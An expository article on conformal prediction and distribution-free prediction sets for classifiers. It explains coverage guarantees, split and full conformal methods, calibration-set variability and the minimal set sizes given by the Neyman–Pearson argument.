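# Distribution-free prediction sets and confidence regions for classifiers

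## What does a set-valued classifier promise, and what does "distribution-free" mean?

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or a patient record, and returns one label from a fixed list of K. Statisticians usually judge it by its error rate, the probability that the label it returns differs from the true one. A set-valued classifier may return several labels at once, and it counts as correct if the true label is among them. Given a blurred photograph of a flower, for example, it might return three species where an ordinary classifier has to pick one. Distribution-free methods build such sets so that they contain the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, say 90%, whatever process generated the data.

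The classifier outputs a set of labels, but only one label is true. This differs from multi-label classification, where an encyclopedia article can belong to five categories at once. Here the flower has one species, and the extra labels reflect uncertainty about which one it is.

The doubt is often justified. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, contrasts two standard image collections. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classifiers err less than 1% of the time. On ImageNet, a far more varied collection of photographs, a strong model from 2017 erred on about 20%. Some of these errors come from the pictures themselves. Some pictures contain several objects but are labeled with only one, and others show an antelope that could pass for an impala, a gazelle or a hartebeest. Even a very good classifier will get some of these wrong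 if it must give one answer.

### Why a classifier's own scores carry no guarantee

Most classifiers also produce numbers that look like probabilities, such as 0.7 for impala and 0.2 for gazelle. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) say in *Distribution-free binary classification* that there is no basis for reading the 0.7 as the chance that the animal is an impala without strong assumptions about the data, which may not hold in practice.

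The scores can mislead partly because they look like probabilities by construction. The last layer of a neural network typically applies the softmax, which exponentiates K raw values and divides each result by the sum of the results. The outputs are positive and sum to one for any raw values, even those of an untrained network. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct probabilities either. Suppose two classifiers choose the same label as each other on every input, but one always gives its choice a score of 0.99 and the other 0.6. Their error rates are identical, so at most one of the two scores can match how often the choice is correct.

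An obvious way to build a 90% set is to list the labels from most to least probable and stop once their probabilities add up to 0.9. If the probabilities are the true ones, this gives 90% coverage at every input. Chzhen and colleagues warn that the theoretical guarantee often fails in practice when a model's estimates are used instead, so a reliable guarantee has to rest on something other than those estimates.

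### Two targets: the label and its probability

X denotes a random input and Y its label. In a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, the *label probability* π(x) is the true probability that an input x has label 1. With K classes, p(y|x) is the true probability of label y at x. These probabilities are properties of the process that generates the data, and nobody observes them. For example, if patients with a certain record develop a disease 30% of the time, a hospital's data contain each patient's outcome, 0 or 1, but not the probability 0.3.

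A *prediction set* C(x) is a set of labels, and its target is the label that will actually occur. The method has n labelled examples to work with and then receives a new input X′ whose label Y′ is unknown. The usual requirement is

P( Y′ ∈ C(X′) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted error rate, so that α = 0.1 asks for 90%. The probability on the left is the *coverage* of the set. It averages over the new input and also over the examples that went into building C, which is why statisticians call it *marginal* coverage.

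Marginal coverage is an average over inputs, so a method that always succeeds on nine tenths of inputs and always fails on the rest has 90% coverage. Two stronger requirements are *class-conditional coverage*, which must hold separately among the inputs of each true class, and *coverage for each input*, which must hold at every value x.

A *confidence interval for the label probability* is a range of numbers meant to contain π(X′), which is a fixed feature of the distribution. The requirement has the same form, with the label replaced by its probability: P( π(X′) ∈ C(X′) ) ≥ 1 − α. Barber (2020) points out in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that this is a fairly weak requirement, since it too holds only on average over new inputs.

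The right target depends on what the user wants to know. For the patient with a 30% risk, a valid 90% prediction set will usually be {0, 1}, which means only that the patient may or may not fall ill. An interval from 0.28 to 0.32 for the risk would be much more useful to a doctor deciding on preventive treatment. Barber argues on these grounds that when labels are inherently noisy, covering the label is not a meaningful goal and one should target the label probability directly. For the photograph of the antelope, the prediction set looks like the better tool because the question is which animal it shows.

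A *confidence region* also targets the label probability, but it covers the whole function π from inputs to probabilities at once. *Resampled Confidence Regions with Exponential Shrinkage for the Regression Function* (Tamás and Csáji, 2023) builds a random set of candidate functions that contains the true function with a probability the user chooses. This differs from having an interval at each x, because a region can be small in average squared distance and still include functions that are far from π at some inputs. For example, a candidate might equal π everywhere except on a tiny patch of inputs, where it jumps to 1. The squared gap between the two functions, averaged over all inputs, is almost zero, even though they differ greatly inside the patch.

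### The fair coin

Gupta and colleagues show how much the two targets can differ using the case where π(x) = 0.5 for every x, so each label is a fair coin toss whatever the input.

The ideal confidence interval is the single point 0.5, because someone who knew the distribution would report that and always be right.

The ideal prediction set is large, and more knowledge does not help. At any input, the empty set contains the label with probability 0, a set with one label contains it with probability 1/2, and {0, 1} contains it for certain. Let q₁ be the fraction of inputs that receive one label and q₂ the fraction that receive both. Coverage is then q₁/2 + q₂, and since q₁ can be at most 1 − q₂, coverage is at most (1 − q₂)/2 + q₂ = (1 + q₂)/2. Requiring this to reach 1 − α gives

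q₂ ≥ 1 − 2α.

At α = 0.1, at least 80% of inputs must receive both labels. The other 20% can each receive a single guessed label, which is right half the time, so total coverage is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This calculation doesn't depend on the sample size, so the 80% minimum holds even with unlimited data.

More data can reduce ignorance about π, but no amount of it makes the next toss predictable. Under classical assumptions, such as a smooth π, a confidence interval narrows as the sample grows. Without assumptions, confidence intervals are harder to provide than prediction sets. Barber proved that when the inputs are continuous, the expected length of a distribution-free interval has a lower bound that holds at every sample size, and this bound is above zero in some cases, including the fair coin.

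### What "distribution-free" covers

A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, at any finite sample size. The user fixes one procedure first, and the guarantee must then hold for that procedure whatever the true distribution is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) adds that the guarantee places no conditions on the underlying model either, so a badly fitted model still yields valid sets, though they may be very large.

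Classical statistical guarantees are weaker because they depend on assumptions about the data's distribution. Confidence intervals from a logistic regression are correct only if the label probability follows the logistic formula. Nonparametric methods drop the formula but assume smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities. If the assumption is false, the stated confidence level is wrong, and the error may not be visible in the data.

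A distribution-free guarantee still assumes that the old and new data are alike, usually in the sense of *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the data points stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable data need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary values that come out as (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each and as (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so they are exchangeable. Each value is 1 half the time, so if they were independent they would agree half the time, but they agree only a quarter of the time.

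The Bahadur–Savage theorem, a classical result, shows how strong the requirement "for every distribution" is. Suppose we want a distribution-free confidence interval for the mean of a quantity with no upper or lower limit, and the data come from a distribution with mean 0. If we change that distribution so that it produces the value one billion with probability one in a million, the mean becomes 1,000. A sample of 1,000 points will contain that value with probability of only about 0.001, so the two distributions are nearly impossible to tell apart. An interval that is valid for the altered distribution must usually contain 1,000, so it must usually contain 1,000 on the original data too. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so the interval has infinite expected length, even for a normal distribution.

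Label probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they do not have this particular problem, but an undetectable change in the distribution can still move them. Prediction sets for a new label mostly avoid this difficulty, at least for marginal coverage, because their target is one more draw of the same kind as the examples already observed. Exchangeability relates the new draw directly to the old ones, so we don't need to estimate a hidden quantity.

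### Why coverage alone is cheap

A set-valued classifier can achieve 1 − α coverage without using any data. For each new input, it returns all K labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set with probability α. The full set always contains the true label and the empty set never does, so coverage is exactly 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues present this procedure as an example of a valid but completely uninformative answer. Because the random choice ignores both the input and the label, coverage is 1 − α within each class and at every x, so requiring these stricter kinds of coverage does not rule the procedure out. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the sets contain 900 labels on average.

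*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), which deals with numerical predictions that arrive one after another, uses a similar but deterministic "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline. For a 90% target, it outputs an infinite interval in nine of every ten steps and an empty one in the other, so its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each cycle. The baseline is meant to check the coverage measurements, but it also shows that readers can't judge how useful a predictor is from a table that reports only coverage.

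*Set size*, the number of labels in the set, exposes such procedures. It is usually averaged over inputs, and Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, call this average the ambiguity of the classifier. The equivalent for confidence intervals is length.

The average size of the sets should be judged relative to the difficulty of the problem. For the fair coin, each label in a set adds 1/2 to the chance of covering the truth, so average size is always twice the coverage. Every method with 90% coverage therefore has average size 1.8, and the trivial procedure is as good as any other. If instead π(x) is 0.98 for half of the inputs and 0.02 for the rest, someone who knows this can return only the likelier label and cover the truth 98% of the time with sets of size 1. The trivial procedure's main defect is that its average size stays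 at 1.8 even though this problem is easier.

So a guarantee needs two numbers, one for coverage and one for size. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) treats coverage as a feasibility condition that a procedure must meet before it makes sense to compare expected lengths. It is also common to fix the size and let coverage vary. The official ImageNet competition, for example, scored models on whether the true label was among their five best guesses. Chzhen and colleagues note that this controls size exactly but does not control the error rate, and that it gives an obvious picture as many labels as a confusing one. They do not regard any one arrangement as best for all purposes. Still, where an error could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, it seems natural to fix the coverage and then make the sets as small as possible.

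### Origins

The main technique for building distribution-free prediction sets is conformal prediction, which scores each label by how badly it fits the input and keeps the labels that score below a threshold. Its precursors include the tolerance regions that Wilks studied in the 1940s. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the earliest form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders another in 1999. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the version that sets the threshold on held-out data, and in 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory into a book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The book already covered distribution-free intervals for label probabilities, which it called "weakly valid probability estimators". *Classification with confidence* (Lei, 2014) made set size a prominent question in classification. For the two-class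 case, Lei looked for two regions of the input space, one per class, each containing its own class at a rate the user specifies, and minimised the probability of their overlap, where the classifier returns both labels. Sadinle and colleagues (journal version 2019) extended this to any number of classes by minimising the expected number of labels subject to a coverage requirement.

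## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage from a finite sample?

Conformal prediction keeps the labels whose scores do not exceed a threshold, so the difficulty is choosing that threshold. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training data and will fit new examples less well. A threshold taken from the training scores would therefore usually be too low, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, and the sets would miss the true label too often.

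*Split* conformal prediction measures the model's fit on labelled examples that were not used in training. *Full* conformal prediction adds the new input to the training data and retrains the model once for each label the input might have.

### Split conformal prediction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and use it to define a score s(x, y), which is larger the worse label y fits input x. A simple choice is one minus the classifier's estimated probability of y.
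2. Take n calibration examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of each at its true label: Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) no larger than the threshold.

For n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.85, then with the simple score above, the rule keeps every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with estimates of 0.55 for impala, 0.30 for gazelle and 0.10 for hartebeest gets the set {impala, gazelle}.

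A poor classifier does not reduce coverage, because it gives the true labels of the calibration examples high nonconformity scores, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger.

With very few calibration examples, k can exceed n. For a 90% target this happens when n is 8 or less, and for a 99% target when n is 98 or less. The convention is then to treat the threshold as infinite, so the prediction set includes every label.

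### The proof

The coverage guarantee relies on the ranks of the scores. If n+1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the last score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain this with an unordered "bag" of data. If we see the n+1 examples in the bag but not which one is new, each has the same chance, 1/(n+1), of being the new one, because reordering exchangeable data doesn't change their joint distribution. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank.

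Now let S′ be the score of the new input at its true label. The set contains that label exactly when S′ is at most the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below S′, or in other words when S′ ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores. By the rank lemma the probability is

k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the coverage is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). With n = 19, the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With n = 20, k is 19 and the coverage is 19/21, about 90.5%.

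The "+1" in the formula for k matters most in small samples. With 10 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, the correct k is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which gives coverage of 10/11, about 91%. Without the "+1", k would be 9, and coverage would be only 9/11, about 82%.

The correction amounts to counting the new example as an error in advance. With 19 calibration examples, the threshold leaves one uncovered. Counting the new example as a second error gives 2 out of 20, which is exactly the permitted 10%.

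Ties cannot lower the coverage, because the rule keeps labels whose score equals the threshold, but they can raise it far above the target. Suppose the score is 0 for the classifier's first choice and 1 for every other label, and the classifier is right 85% of the time. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold will almost certainly be 1, so the rule returns every label and coverage is 100%. The upper bound fails here because nearly all the scores are tied. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a randomised version of the method that removes this excess coverage.

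The proof requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable. If all the examples are exchangeable, training on separate data ensures this, because the score is a fixed function once training ends. A user can easily break this condition by accident, for example by calibrating two models on the same calibration data, keeping the one with the lower error on those data, and reusing its threshold. The calibration data have then helped choose the score, so the 1−α guarantee no longer applies.

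### Full conformal prediction

Someone who splits 1,000 labelled examples into 500 for training and 500 for calibration gets a worse model and a noisier threshold than all 1,000 could give. Full conformal prediction uses all of the examples for both purposes.

For each candidate label y, we add the new input to the data with label y and train the model on all n+1 examples. We then score all n+1 examples with that model and keep y if the new example's score is at most the k-th smallest of the other n scores, with k as before.

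A small example, in which each input is a single number, shows why the refitting matters. Class A has five examples, at 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and class B has four, at 9, 10, 11 and 12. The model is the average of each class, and an example's score is its distance from the average of its own class. With n = 9 and α = 0.1, k is 9, so we keep a label unless the new example has the largest of the ten scores. The new input is 6.

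- Try label A. The average of class A, now including 6, is 3.33. The new example's score is 2.67, while the old example at 0 has a score of 3.33. The new example is not the worst fit, so we keep A.
- Try label B. The average of class B becomes 9.6, and the new example's score is 3.6. The largest score among the other nine is 2.8, so we drop B.

The prediction set is {A}. Without the refit, the average of class B would have been 10.5, and the new input would have been 4.5 away from it. With the refit, the new example shifts the average towards itself, as every old example already has, so the ten scores are comparable.

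The proof is the same as before. When y is the true label, the n+1 examples are exchangeable and the model treats them all alike, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank lemma applies. Wrong values of y affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

The usual form of conformal prediction requires a score that does not depend on the order of the training examples. Split conformal prediction meets this requirement because its score does not depend on the calibration data at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat it as a special case of full conformal prediction.

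Full conformal prediction needs K training runs for every new input, where K is the number of labels, so 1,000 labels and 1,000 inputs would take a million runs. Split conformal prediction needs only one run in total, so people use it more often in practice.

### Both methods invert a permutation test

A permutation test checks whether data are exchangeable. It computes a statistic on every ordering of the data, and its p-value is the fraction of orderings whose statistic is at least as large as that of the actual order. If the data are exchangeable, a p-value of α or less occurs with probability at most α.

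To get a prediction set from such a test, take the n labelled examples followed by the new input with candidate label y, and let the statistic be the score of whichever example comes last. Each example comes last in the same number of orderings, so the p-value reduces to

p(y) = (1 + the number of old examples with scores at least as large as the new one) / (n+1).

The conformal set contains the labels with p(y) > α. In the example with nine points, label A has a p-value of 2/10 and label B has 1/10, so at α = 0.1 the set contains only A. With n = 19 and the same α, the test rejects a label when at most one calibration score is at least as large as the label's score. It therefore keeps the labels that score at or below the second-largest calibration score, which is the same threshold as before.

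Statisticians have long known of the link between conformal prediction and hypothesis testing, and many describe the hypothesis under test as "the new label equals y". In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prefer the hypothesis that the whole sequence of n+1 examples has an exchangeable distribution. A label stays in the prediction set if the test does not reject exchangeability when the last example is given that label.

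This change fits the standard theory, in which a hypothesis concerns a distribution. It also shows that the score can depend on the order of the data. A permutation test is valid for any statistic, so such a score still gives coverage as long as we compute it for every ordering. We use scores that ignore order because they make the calculation feasible. With 19 old examples and one new one, ignoring order reduces about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings to 20 comparisons.

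### Every method valid for exchangeable data is conformal

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's 2005 book already contained a converse to the coverage theorem. Tibshirani and colleagues derive a version of it from hypothesis-testing results of the 1930s to 1950s. In their version, suppose a method turns n labelled examples and a new input into a prediction set, and its coverage is at least 1−α for every exchangeable distribution. Then there is a score for which the permutation test above returns exactly the same sets. If the method also ignores the order of the examples, it is an ordinary full conformal predictor.

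The proof starts by shuffling any n+1 labelled examples so that every ordering is equally likely. The shuffled examples are exchangeable, so the method must miss the last label in at most a fraction α of the orderings. We then define a statistic that is 1 for orderings in which the method misses the last label and 0 for the rest.

The method and the test agree on every dataset. If the method misses the label on the actual ordering, the p-value is the fraction of orderings on which it misses, which is at most α, so the test also drops the label. If the method covers the label, the observed statistic is 0. Every ordering has a statistic at least that large, so the p-value is 1 and the test keeps the label.

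Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore argue that anyone unhappy with the results of conformal prediction should look for a better score rather than a different order-blind method. The choice of score determines how large the sets are, but the theorem doesn't show how to find a good one, because the score in its proof only records whether some existing method succeeded.

The theorem assumes that a method is valid for all exchangeable distributions. Tibshirani and colleagues warn that the argument breaks down for methods that only need to be valid for independent draws from the same distribution, and they show this with two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Their example leads to a method for predicting the second toss from the first with 75% coverage. The method returns {0} if the first toss is 0 and {0, 1} if it is 1.

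This method errs only when the tosses are 0 and then 1. If the tosses are independent and each is 1 with probability p, this happens with probability p(1−p), which never exceeds 1/4, so coverage is at least 75% for any p. If the tosses instead always come out as one 0 and one 1, with either order equally likely, they are still exchangeable, but coverage is only 50%.

The method is valid for independent tosses but is not conformal. It also returns smaller sets than any method that is valid for every exchangeable distribution. Such a method may miss on at most a quarter of the two orderings of any pair of tosses, so it can't miss on either and must always return {0, 1}. One earlier toss is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how much smaller the sets could be with realistic sample sizes.

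The gap also depends on allowing coverage to exceed the target. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if a method's error rate is *exactly* α for independent draws from every continuous distribution, then its error rate averaged over the orderings of a bag of data must also be α for almost every bag. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention that Vovk extended the theorem in 2025 and 2026 to methods whose guarantees hold only for independent draws.

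### How much one calibration set can miss by

The 1−α guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs. A hospital that calibrates a classifier once and uses it for years has only one calibration set, so its long-run coverage could be above or below 1−α.

For split conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how far coverage strays from its target. Assume the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and let F(t) be the probability that a new example's score at its true label is at most t. Once the calibration data fix the threshold, coverage over all future inputs is F evaluated at that threshold.

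If the scores have a continuous distribution, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its average is k/(n+1), which agrees with the rank lemma. The distribution of coverage does not depend on the quality of the classifier, the number of labels or the distribution of the data.

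With n = 19 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation about 0.065. The chance that coverage falls below c is 19c¹⁸ − 18c¹⁹, so about 42% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, 8% give less than 80%, and 1% give less than 70%. With n = 999, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), the standard deviation is about 0.0095, and more than 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%.

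Errors on different inputs are linked because the prediction sets share one threshold. With 19 calibration examples, the sets for two new inputs are both correct with probability (18 × 19)/(20 × 21), or about 81.4%. If the two events were independent, the probability would be 81%.

When scores have ties, coverage is at least as good as the Beta distribution indicates. The Beta result requires independent data, whereas exchangeability was enough for average coverage. Suppose a pool contains exactly 20 different records, and 19 are chosen at random for calibration, leaving the last as the new case. The data are exchangeable and average coverage is 90%. But the 19 calibration records determine which record is left, so coverage for any one calibration set is either 0 or 1.

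### A stricter threshold

Users who need assurance about their own calibration set can choose a higher threshold, so that coverage is at least 1−α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, not just on average. Because the Beta distribution of coverage is known, they can set the threshold using the smallest k for which a Beta(k, n+1−k) variable has probability at most δ of falling below 1−α.

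Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, recommend this for fast engineering models that stand in for computationally demanding simulations. Calibration data for these models are often scarce, and a failure can be dangerous. For instance, even a large dataset can contain few examples for each region of an aircraft's surface.

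In a simulation of 10,000 calibration sets of 100 examples each, with a 90% target, the coverages matched the Beta distribution. Around 46% of the resulting predictors covered less than 90% of new cases (the Beta formula gives 45%), and around 10% covered less than 86%.

The table shows the same calculation at several sample sizes, with a target of 90% coverage. The stricter threshold reaches that target for at least 95% of calibration sets.

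| Calibration examples | Usual threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Calibration sets with coverage below 90% | Stricter threshold | Average coverage with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 0.065 | 42% | none | – |
| 29 | 27th smallest | 0.054 | 43% | 29th smallest | 96.7% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 0.030 | 45% | 96th smallest | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.0095 | 48% | 916th smallest | 91.5% |

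Under the usual rule, more calibration data make shortfalls in coverage smaller but not less common. The share of calibration sets that fall short moves towards one half, because the distribution of coverage becomes narrow and nearly symmetric around the target.

With 19 examples, no finite threshold meets the stricter goal. Even if we use the largest of the 19 scores, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9¹⁹, about 13.5%. The smallest calibration set that works has 29 examples, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is above 5%.

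This assurance requires larger prediction sets. At n = 100, the sets must cover 95% on average for the user to be fairly sure of 90% coverage. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the sets too large to be useful, and suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence in that case. The increase in set size disappears as the calibration set grows, because the two thresholds converge.

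A user can also keep the usual threshold and report a lower bound on its coverage. With 19 calibration examples, they can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 77%. I expect many users to find this more informative than the 90% average, particularly when they can't collect more data.

Measuring coverage on test data adds its own noise. If the true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured on 1,000 independent test examples has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Using 1,000 calibration examples causes as much variation, so a measured coverage of 88% doesn't by itself show a problem.

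### Full conformal prediction has no such assurance

The Beta calculation relied on the scores being independent once the model was fixed. That argument fails for full conformal prediction, where every score depends on the whole dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conclusion can also fail. For any distribution whose inputs are nonatomic (no single input value has positive probability), there is a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on a share of training sets that approaches at least α as n grows.

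The score is artificial. Each input falls into one of n equally likely bins, numbered from 0 to n−1. An example's score depends on the remainder when the sum of all the other examples' bin numbers is divided by n. The score is 1 if this remainder is below a cutoff N, which is slightly less than αn, and 0 otherwise.

The new example's score depends only on the "other examples", which are the training data, so it is the same for every new input and every label we try. With probability N/n, slightly less than α, the remainder computed from the training data is below the cutoff and every new example scores 1. Usually only about a fraction N/n of the training examples score 1, which is too few to raise the threshold above 0, so the method then rejects every label for every new input.

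For the remaining training sets, the new example scores 0 and the method returns all the labels. Average coverage is still at least 1−α, as guaranteed, but the errors are concentrated in a few training sets, for which the classifier never returns anything useful. The method resembles the trivial procedure that returns all the labels or none at random, except that a single random draw of the training set decides the outcome for every future input.

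The lower bound on the share of bad training sets approaches α slowly. With α = 0.1, the formula in the proof gives a bound of about 1.5% at n = 1,000 and about 8.9% at n = 100,000.

This is a worst case, using a score nobody would choose in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect that with ordinary scores, full conformal prediction will often have coverage close to the target for most training sets. They also leave open whether a guarantee is possible when the inputs are discrete. Still, the theorem rules out a guarantee for full conformal prediction that holds for every score, and split conformal prediction has such a guarantee. Someone who needs a firm statement about one particular dataset therefore has a reason to prefer the split version, even if they have the computing power to run the full one.

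## How small can the sets be at a given coverage?

Conformal prediction gives the promised coverage with any score, so a better score is one that gives smaller sets. To find the best score, we can start by assuming that we know the label probabilities p(y|x) exactly and want the smallest average set size that still gives 1−α coverage.

### The best rule for someone who knows the probabilities

Adding label y to the set at input x costs one unit of size and raises the chance that the set contains the true label by p(y|x). Common inputs count for more than rare ones in both the average size and the coverage, so their frequency cancels out. Every label at every input therefore has the same price, but some labels buy much more coverage than others. The cheapest way to reach 1−α is to add labels in order of p(y|x), starting with the highest across all inputs, and to stop when coverage reaches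 1−α. This amounts to a rule with one threshold t:

keep label y at input x whenever p(y|x) ≥ t.

Sadinle and colleagues call the result the least ambiguous set-valued classifier. The threshold t is chosen so that the true label's probability falls below t in a fraction α of cases.

Suppose there are three labels. Half of the inputs are easy, with label probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other half are hard, with 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. The table adds the labels in order.

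| Labels added | p(y\|x) | Average size so far | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label, easy inputs | 0.98 | 0.5 | 49% |
| Likeliest label, hard inputs | 0.50 | 1.0 | 74% |
| Second label, hard inputs | 0.32 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Third label, hard inputs | 0.18 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Other two labels, easy inputs | 0.01 | 3.0 | 100% |

At 90% coverage, the rule returns one label for easy inputs and two for hard ones, with an average size of 1.5. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% adds half a label on average, and raising it from 99% to 100% adds a whole label.

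Coverage is uneven, at 98% on easy inputs and 82% on hard ones, because the rule only minimizes average set size at a given overall coverage, and raising coverage on hard inputs takes larger sets. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) note the same tilt towards easy inputs in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* when the score is based on a classifier's estimated probability of the label. Adaptive scores give more even coverage but larger sets.

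A common alternative is to let a classifier abstain when it is unsure, which is like returning either one label or all K. In the example, a classifier that abstains on 64% of the hard inputs reaches 90% coverage with an average size of 1.64. Sadinle and colleagues found larger gaps on real data. When they sorted abalones into three age groups from their measurements, with a 90% target, the threshold rule averaged 1.78 labels and abstention averaged 2.02. On handwritten digits at 98% coverage, the threshold rule averaged 1.27 labels and abstention 2.09. Abstention does worse because a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 gets all ten labels instead of two.

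### The Neyman–Pearson argument

The shopping argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to test one hypothesis against another. The proof is short. Let C be the threshold rule, with coverage exactly 1−α, and let D be any other rule with coverage of at least 1−α. For each pair (x, y), consider the product

(1 if C keeps y, else 0, minus 1 if D keeps y, else 0) × (p(y|x) − t).

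This product is never negative. If only C keeps y, then p(y|x) is at least t and both factors are non-negative. If only D keeps y, then p(y|x) is below t and both factors are negative. If the rules agree, the product is zero. Summing over labels and averaging over inputs gives

coverage(C) − coverage(D) ≥ t × (size(C) − size(D)).

D's coverage is at least as high as C's, so the left side is zero or negative. Since t is positive, the average size of C can't exceed that of D.

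We can also read this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the pair (x, y) comes from the true distribution, and the alternative is that x does but y is drawn uniformly at random from the K labels. The chance that the test keeps a random label is the average set size divided by K, so the smallest sets at a given coverage come from the test that rejects random labels most often. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that test rejects the pairs that are much likelier under the alternative than under the null, which are those with small p(y|x).

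Sadinle and colleagues assume that p(Y|X), the probability of the label that actually occurs, equals t with probability zero. The example breaks this assumption because p(Y|X) takes only five values. A threshold can still give exactly 90% coverage, but not exactly 95%, because including the third label on all hard inputs raises coverage from 90% to 99%. We need only five of those nine points, so we include it for 5/9 of the hard inputs, which gives an average size of 1.78. If the inputs are continuous, we can use a fixed subset of them. Otherwise the rule may need to choose at random.

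### Why some sets are empty

The threshold rule returns an empty set when every label at an input has a probability below t. This must happen for some inputs when the labels are easy to predict and the coverage target is low. Suppose the most likely label is right 99% of the time and the target is 90%. Returning that label for a random 91% of inputs and an empty set for the rest gives 90% coverage with an average size of 0.91. The optimal rule's average size is no larger, so it must return an empty set for at least 9% of inputs. Chzhen and colleagues also saw average sizes below one in their experiments on image collections.

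The optimal rule gives empty sets to the inputs whose most likely label has the lowest probability. With a 70% target in the example above, every easy input gets a label, but 16% of the hard inputs get none. This puts the permitted errors where a guess is least likely to be right, but an empty set is an odd answer for a user who wants to know which labels are plausible.

Sadinle and colleagues take the presence of empty sets as a sign that the classes are well separated relative to the target, so the user may be able to afford higher coverage. They also discuss several ways to remove empty sets:

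- **Fill each one with the likeliest label.** This increases the average size by exactly the share of empty sets. The result is within that amount of the smallest size possible without empty sets. With two labels it is optimal, because empty sets only occur when t is above 1/2, and then no input gets two labels. The drawback is that an input with three equally likely labels gets one label and looks unambiguous.
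- **Lower the threshold to 1/K.** Some label always has a probability of at least 1/K, so no set can be empty. With 1,000 labels, however, the threshold would be 0.001, and the sets could be very large.
- **Give each class its own threshold and lower these gradually.** At each step, the procedure lowers the threshold that adds least to the average size. It stops when the thresholds sum to 1 or less. The label probabilities at an input sum to 1, so they can't all be below their thresholds after that.

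The gradual method produced an average set size of 1.27 on the handwritten digits. Many of the images that received several labels only after this step were hard even for people to read, so a single label would have been misleading.

### The best possible sets from a finite sample

The threshold t guarantees coverage only for the distribution it came from. Could some clever distribution-free method beat conformal prediction on size?

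Tibshirani and colleagues show that none can if the score is 1/p(y|x). Their theorem assumes that the n labelled examples and the new one are independent draws from one distribution, and that p(y|x) is above zero for every label and almost every input. It compares all methods whose coverage is at least 1−α for every exchangeable distribution. Among these, a randomised conformal predictor with score 1/p(y|x) has the smallest expected size, at any sample size. The predictor computes

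p-value(y) = (number of old scores above the new one + V × number of scores equal to it) / (n+1),

where V is a random number between 0 and 1 and the second count includes the new score itself. It keeps the labels with p-values above α.

The proof again uses the unordered bag of n+1 examples. Under exchangeability, each example is equally likely to be the new one. Under the alternative hypothesis, the new example's label is chosen uniformly at random. Given the bag, the chance that a particular example is the new one is then proportional to 1/p(y|x), because an improbable label is more likely to be the random one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test rejects exchangeability when the new example is among the fraction α of the bag with the largest values of 1/p(y|x). The conformal test with score 1/p(y|x) does this for every bag, so it is the best test overall.

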